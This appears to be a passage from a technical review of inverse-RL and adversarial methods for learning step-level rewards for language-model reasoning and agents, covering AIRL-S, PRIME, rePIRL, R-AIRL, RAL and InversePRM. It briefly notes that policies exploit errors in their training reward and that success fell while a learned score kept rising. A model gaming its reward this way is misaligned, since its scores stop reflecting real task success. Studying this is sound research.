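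2. The scorer learns to tell the solutions in the buffer from the policy's new ones.
3. The policy trains on the scorer's step rewards and on the checker's grades.
4. New right solutions enter the buffer, and low-quality ones leave it.

The discriminator has AIRL's usual form, with a reasoning step as the action. The reward for a step is therefore f − log π, where f is the scorer's output and π is the current policy's probability of the step. The policy's objective weights this reward by λ and the checker's grades by 1 − λ. It uses the grades through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces solutions that score above the average for their question.

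The checker also selects the demonstrations, so it influences the learned reward even when λ is 1. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) accordingly groups AIRL-S with PRIME as methods that need to know which outcomes are correct. The published AIRL-S algorithm draws its training questions from the buffer, so a question that the initial policy never solves contributes nothing to training.

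After training, Jin and colleagues use the scorer in best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. By default, they choose the answer by weighted majority vote. They weight each solution by its lowest step score, add up the weights of solutions with the same final answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

### Two versions of the claim

The third version of the paper calls the reward "actor-independent" and says the reward can recover an optimal policy. The paper describes PRIME's reward as tied to the policy trained alongside it, and therefore unsuitable for new policies or for search with another generator.

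A 2026 revision drops the theoretical claim. Jin and colleagues now present AIRL-S as a system that connects known components, and they use experiments to support its transfer to other generators. They still call PRIME's reward policy-dependent, but they attribute AIRL-S's advantage over PRIME to "aligning the reward model with the policy distribution during training", which is almost the opposite of independence from the policy.

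### What the step score measures

Suppose the demonstrations are the current policy's own correct solutions, as they are in the first round. Let p be the policy's chance of solving a question, and V(s) its chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution s. By Bayes' rule, the fraction of correct solutions that begin with s is V(s)/p times the fraction of all the policy's solutions that do.

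For the best possible discriminator, f − log π is the logarithm of how much more often the demonstrator takes a step than the policy does. In text, each partial solution can arise in only one way, so this ratio is the factor just given for the partial solution s' that the step produces:

f − log π = log V(s') − log p.

So the training signal measures how likely the current policy is to succeed after the step. Math-Shepherd uses rollouts to estimate the same kind of probability. An implicit reward trained perfectly with the cross-entropy loss on answers from the reference model also gives a partial solution the score β(log V(s') − log p), but with the reference's success rates in place of the policy's. The policy and the reference are the same model at the start of training, so in the ideal case AIRL-S and PRIME then give the same step scores, apart from the factor β.

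The earlier example with two openings shows the consequence for search. The current policy chooses each opening half the time, so p is 55%.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy solves the problem | 90% | 20% |
| AIRL-S training signal, f − log π | 0.49 | −1.01 |
| f alone | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| Implicit reward with β = 1 | 0.49 | −1.01 |
| New generator solves the problem | 30% | 80% |

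All three scores favour opening A, but the new generator usually fails from there. Removing −log π takes the policy out of the formula, but f still reflects the policy's success rates because the policy produced the demonstrations.

As with AIRL in general, at the exact optimum the training signal is zero for every step the policy takes, and f equals the demonstrator's log-policy. Fine-tuning a model on the right solutions would produce the same f.

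The signal need not fade gradually as training approaches this point. In reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), for example, Bou and colleagues train a judge to tell reference answers from generated ones. The generator's only reward is the judge's estimated probability that an answer is a reference. On four-digit multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, but its scores still tracked the size of the generator's errors.

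A judge can have low overall accuracy and still provide useful rewards. Each problem has one right answer, so the judge cannot distinguish a right generated answer from the reference. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the ideal judge gives right answers a score of 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 0.51, and wrong answers a score of 0. Its overall accuracy is only 52.5%, but a new learner could still use these scores as rewards. However, once the generator stops making a certain mistake, the judge may lose the ability to recognise it. In their hardest experiment, Bou and colleagues therefore kept training the judge on old generations too, and it continued to recognise them.

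It is less clear which score AIRL-S uses in search. The appendix names the trained reward r_φ as the algorithm's output and refers throughout to the "PRM reward". This could mean the full signal f − log π, in which case the search has to run the trained policy as well as the scorer, or only the network's output, f. With f, the default ranking rule can penalize answers for appearing often, because f is a log-probability at the optimum and so is never positive. If forty solutions reach the same answer, each with a lowest score of −0.5, their total is −20, and an answer that appears once with a score of −3 beats them. The full signal has the same problem whenever a solution's lowest score is negative. Since the rule works well in the experiments, probably either the program converts the scores into positive numbers first or the learned scores differ a good deal from the ideal ones.

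### Do AIRL's theorems apply to text?

Fu and colleagues' guarantee for new dynamics holds only if the reward depends on the state alone and all states in the environment are linked. AIRL-S does not restrict its scorer to depend on the state alone. The restriction would achieve little for text anyway, because the state after a step includes the step itself. A reward for that state can therefore equal any function of the previous text and the step, including a policy's log-probability of the step.

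The linking condition also fails. Two partial solutions are linked only if they continue the same text, so an opening is never linked to its own continuations. The small world branches in the same way. If we subtract 5 from the score of opening A and add 5 to each step that can follow it, every complete solution keeps its total, and the new scores fit the same demonstrations. But a width-one beam search that chose A now chooses B, and the lowest step score of each solution may also change.

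Neither failure prevents using the reward with a new generator, because changing the generator doesn't change the dynamics of text. A new dataset changes only the starting states.

In the unchanged environment, the ideal f satisfies the outcome sense of policy-independence for the training questions in the buffer. A learner that maximises f with an entropy bonus at temperature 1 reproduces the demonstrator, and so writes only right answers. This is optimal only in a narrow sense, because the learner reproduces the mixture of solutions that passed the checker, including those that reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning.

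The ideal also assumes that training covers every partial solution a new learner might write. If a policy gives each token a probability of about 0.9, a particular 200-token solution has a probability of about 7 × 10^−10, so the same solution will almost never appear twice in training. The score for nearly everything a new generator writes therefore depends on how well the network generalises from similar text, and AIRL's theorems provide no guarantee about this.

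### How much does the AIRL-S scorer help?

Training with AIRL-S raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 48.9 to 57.5, about the level of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Jin and colleagues also varied λ to separate the contributions of the learned reward and the checker's grades.

| Reward for the policy | MATH-500 | AMC | MBPP (programming) |
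|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's grades only (λ = 0) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Equal weights (λ = 0.5) | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| Learned reward only (λ = 1) | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

In mathematics, the learned reward alone trained a better policy than the grades alone. Combining them worked best on all three tests.

To test search, Jin and colleagues gave each of four generators 64 attempts per problem and compared four scorers on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. Averaged over the generators, their scorer did best, leading Math-Shepherd's scorer by 2.4 percentage points and an implicit reward model from the developers of PRIME by 1.4. The scorers started from different language models, so part of these differences may come from the starting models rather than from adversarial IRL.

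A more controlled comparison starts every policy from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trains each with one reward, and then uses that same reward to guide best-of-N. The scores are averages over the three mathematics tests.

| Reward used for training and search | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-S | 55.3 | 61.3 | 6.0 |
| PRIME | 50.2 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Math-Shepherd's scorer | 46.9 | 53.3 | 6.4 |
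| Llama-based scorer trained on DeepSeek answers | 50.7 | 57.6 | 6.9 |

AIRL-S has the highest score in both columns, but it already leads before the search begins. Search adds slightly more with either of the fixed scorers, although this order is fragile because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more solved problem raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. Search solved two more AIME problems with each fixed scorer and one more with each of AIRL-S and PRIME. Without AIME, AIRL-S would have the largest gain from search. The comparison supports AIRL-S as a way to train a policy, but gives little evidence about whether its scorer is better for search.

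Using the same reward for both training and search could compound its errors, because a policy learns to exploit the errors of the reward that trains it, and search then selects for the same errors. The gains in the table show no serious damage of this kind, since all four rewards still improved the choice among answers from the policies they had trained.

The best evidence for transfer comes from an older policy based on Mistral-7B and trained with Math-Shepherd's scorer. It solved 28.6% of MATH-500 with a single attempt. With 64 attempts, Math-Shepherd's own scorer raised this to 42.2%, the Llama-based scorer to 44.2% and the AIRL-S scorer to 46.6%. So the AIRL-S scorer helped a much weaker generator from another family, and it beat the next best scorer by 12 problems out of 500. The ranking rule also counts votes, so not all of the improvement over a single attempt is due to the scorers.

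Jin and colleagues also tried each scorer with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter generator. In Monte Carlo tree search, their scorer beat the best alternative by one problem on AIME, two on AMC and five on MATH-500. With beam search, it tied on AIME and led by one problem on AMC and three on MATH-500. Their scorer never did worse than the best alternative in these comparisons, but the differences are small, and none of the models in these transfer tests is large.

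### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

None of these experiments freezes the AIRL-S scorer and trains a new policy on it. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with a similar method. The demonstrations come from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. Training then alternates between a scorer and a policy. The scorer learns from the contrast between the demonstrations and the policy's wrong solutions. Adding the policy's correct solutions to the demonstrations made training more stable.

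The step score has no log π term. The policy's probabilities enter only through importance weights, which are meant to correct for the policy not yet being soft-optimal for the current reward. Each wrong solution has a weight proportional to exp(its reward)/(its probability under the policy). In principle, these weights make the learned reward depend less on the policy it was trained with, but in practice they can be extremely uneven. If two wrong solutions have the same reward but their log-probabilities differ by 20, as can easily happen in long texts, the less probable one has nearly 500 million times the weight of the other.

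To test retraining, Wu and colleagues froze a scorer based on Qwen3-4B-Base and used it to train a new copy of that model on the MATH dataset, without any grades from a checker. The new policy improved substantially and did about as well as one trained with grades. When used to guide search on AIME 2024 problems, the same frozen scorer chose better answers than majority voting, and its advantage persisted as the number of samples grew.

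The new policy started from the same model as the old one, so at first it probably generated text similar to the scorer's training data, which made the test easier. A policy from another model family would better test how the scorer handles unfamiliar text.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used only problems that the base model had failed to solve. Training with grades made little progress for a long time because almost every answer received the same grade. With the learned scorer, the policy improved early and ended with higher accuracy. An advantage of learning from a stronger model is that it can supply demonstrations for such problems, which a buffer of the base model's own correct solutions could not.

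Adding the scorer's reward to the checker's grades raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 38.4% to 41.6% in mathematics, compared with 39.3% for PRIME, and from 35.5% to 39.8% in programming. The learned reward had a tenth of the weight of the grades in these runs. When the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on learned rewards alone, its MATH-500 score rose by 13.6 points to 59.6%, below the 63.6% it reached with grades alone.

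Wu and colleagues also object to PRIME's reward. They argue that a log-ratio can score both steps and whole answers only under strong assumptions, including that each step's reward equals the change in value from one partial answer to the next. But if value means the reference model's soft value, the identity that Yuan and colleagues proved shows that this assumption holds for any two language models. It remains uncertain whether that value is useful for another generator, and the same uncertainty applies to a scorer without a log-ratio.

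### A reward that trains badly but ranks well

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested one reward for training a policy, choosing among the policy's answers, and locating errors in written solutions. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier D on partial solutions and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, so no policy appears in the formula.

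A classifier trained only to tell expert solutions from the policy's could rely on style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count a policy's solution as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are policy solutions with other answers and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. They describe the method as free of external verifiers, although on school mathematics a verifier would make the same comparison with the expert's answer.

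The reward can also depend on the policy through the training data. If all examples came from the policy, the ideal reward for a partial solution would be the log-odds that the policy succeeds from that point, plus a constant. The expert solutions and the inserted errors make the reward less dependent on the policy, but by an unknown amount.

The researchers varied how often the classifier scores a solution. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the model on the expert solutions gave 70.1%.

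| Scores per solution | Policy trained on the reward | Best of 16 answers by the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| One every 15 tokens | 78.8 | 82.5 |
| One per token | 38.4 | 55.7 |

Training with one score per token failed badly, but using the same reward to rerank the failed policy's answers improved results by 17.4 points, the largest gain from reranking in the study. A reward that works poorly for training can therefore still be useful in search, because search only has to rank the answers the generator writes.

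During training, R-AIRL averages the frequent scores over the solution and uses the result for every token, so a policy trained on "dense" rewards still receives one score per answer. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the classifier's many small errors about individual tokens.

Across three models and three datasets, the best of three R-AIRL versions beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Choosing the best version separately for each case somewhat favors R-AIRL. Reranking improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings.

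The transfer test is more relevant to policy-independence. Fanconi and colleagues took answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and ranked them with scorers built on Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B and trained alongside those models' policies. All 18 combinations of scorer and dataset improved on a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. On GSM8K, the Llama-based scorer trained on medical questions gained exactly as much as the one trained on GSM8K itself, 12.1 points, and the two corresponding Qwen-based scorers also tied, at 13.0. These ties look odd and may be the result of a copying error. The conference version, *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concludes only that "part of the signal is reusable".

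To test whether the reward could locate errors, the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. A scorer that judges every 15 tokens located the error 86.1% of the time, the highest figure they report, but chance would give 56%. The same model with one score per token found the error to within a token 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The scorers had trained on expert solutions with inserted errors, so this success may not extend to the mistakes that models make on their own.

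### Judges that see only the answer

Some recent methods need neither a checker nor written reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a policy learns to write expert-like answers while a critic learns to distinguish them from the expert's. One model serves as both policy and critic, and the critic compares answers in pairs. According to Bou and colleagues, this method was less accurate than training with a checker.

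The paper's own method, RAL, uses a separate model as the judge, and this model can be larger than the generator. In the table, the judge has 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | Judge's reward only | Checker's grades only | Fine-tuning on the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 94.9% | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic, in code | 87.8% | 85.8% | 44.9% |
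| Deriving a molecule's formula from its written structure | 81.6% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

Generators trained on the judge's reward did as well as or better than those trained on the checker's, although Bou and colleagues trained the generators with judges for longer. The judge's reward may have worked well because a judge can rate one wrong answer above another, while a checker that gives every attempt zero provides nothing to learn from. Small judges did worse, and on the arithmetic task they stopped improving or declined.

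A judge of this kind has limited use in search because it isn't given the generator's reasoning. It could help choose among finished answers but could not guide a beam search through the reasoning steps. Bou and colleagues discard the judge after training and do not test whether a frozen one could train a new generator. The judge's reward compares the references with the current generator's output, as GAIL's does, and they rely on that comparison changing as the generator improves.

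### Agents in a responsive environment

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, developed InversePRM for agents that act in an external environment. It learns from demonstrations, but what it learns is a Q-function and not a reward for single steps. The two are related by

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(s', a')],

where a' is the action that the current policy would take next. A classifier receives Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a') for each recorded step and learns to separate the demonstrator's steps from those of all the learner's earlier policies. Before each round of training, the current policy supplies a new a' for every record, including the demonstrator's.

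The resulting score, Q, depends on the policy by design, since it estimates how well things will go if the current policy acts from the next turn onwards. It also contains information about how the environment responds. The next policy is trained to maximise Q, with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy, and the cycle repeats.

Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The learner had three billion parameters. The demonstrator had eight billion and won 91.0% of the 134 test games. Fine-tuning the learner on 10,000 of the demonstrator's demonstrations gave a success rate of 63.4%. InversePRM started from a policy at 64.9% and reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. A companion method, AgentPRM, estimates Q from rollouts and final outcomes instead of demonstrations.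 With 70,000 rollouts, it reached 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two.

The Q-function can also guide the agent's choice at each turn. When the initial policy proposed up to 32 actions and the first Q-function picked one, success rose from 64.9% to 69.0%. When the next policy proposed the actions, the same Q-function raised success from 82.8% to 88.0%, even though it estimates outcomes assuming the initial policy takes all later actions. A policy-dependent score can thus help a different policy, at least one trained from the original policy to maximise that score.

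Further training on one fixed score can undo the benefit. In a run of AgentPRM with only 10,000 rollouts, the success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the learned score kept rising. To detect the problem, Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together.
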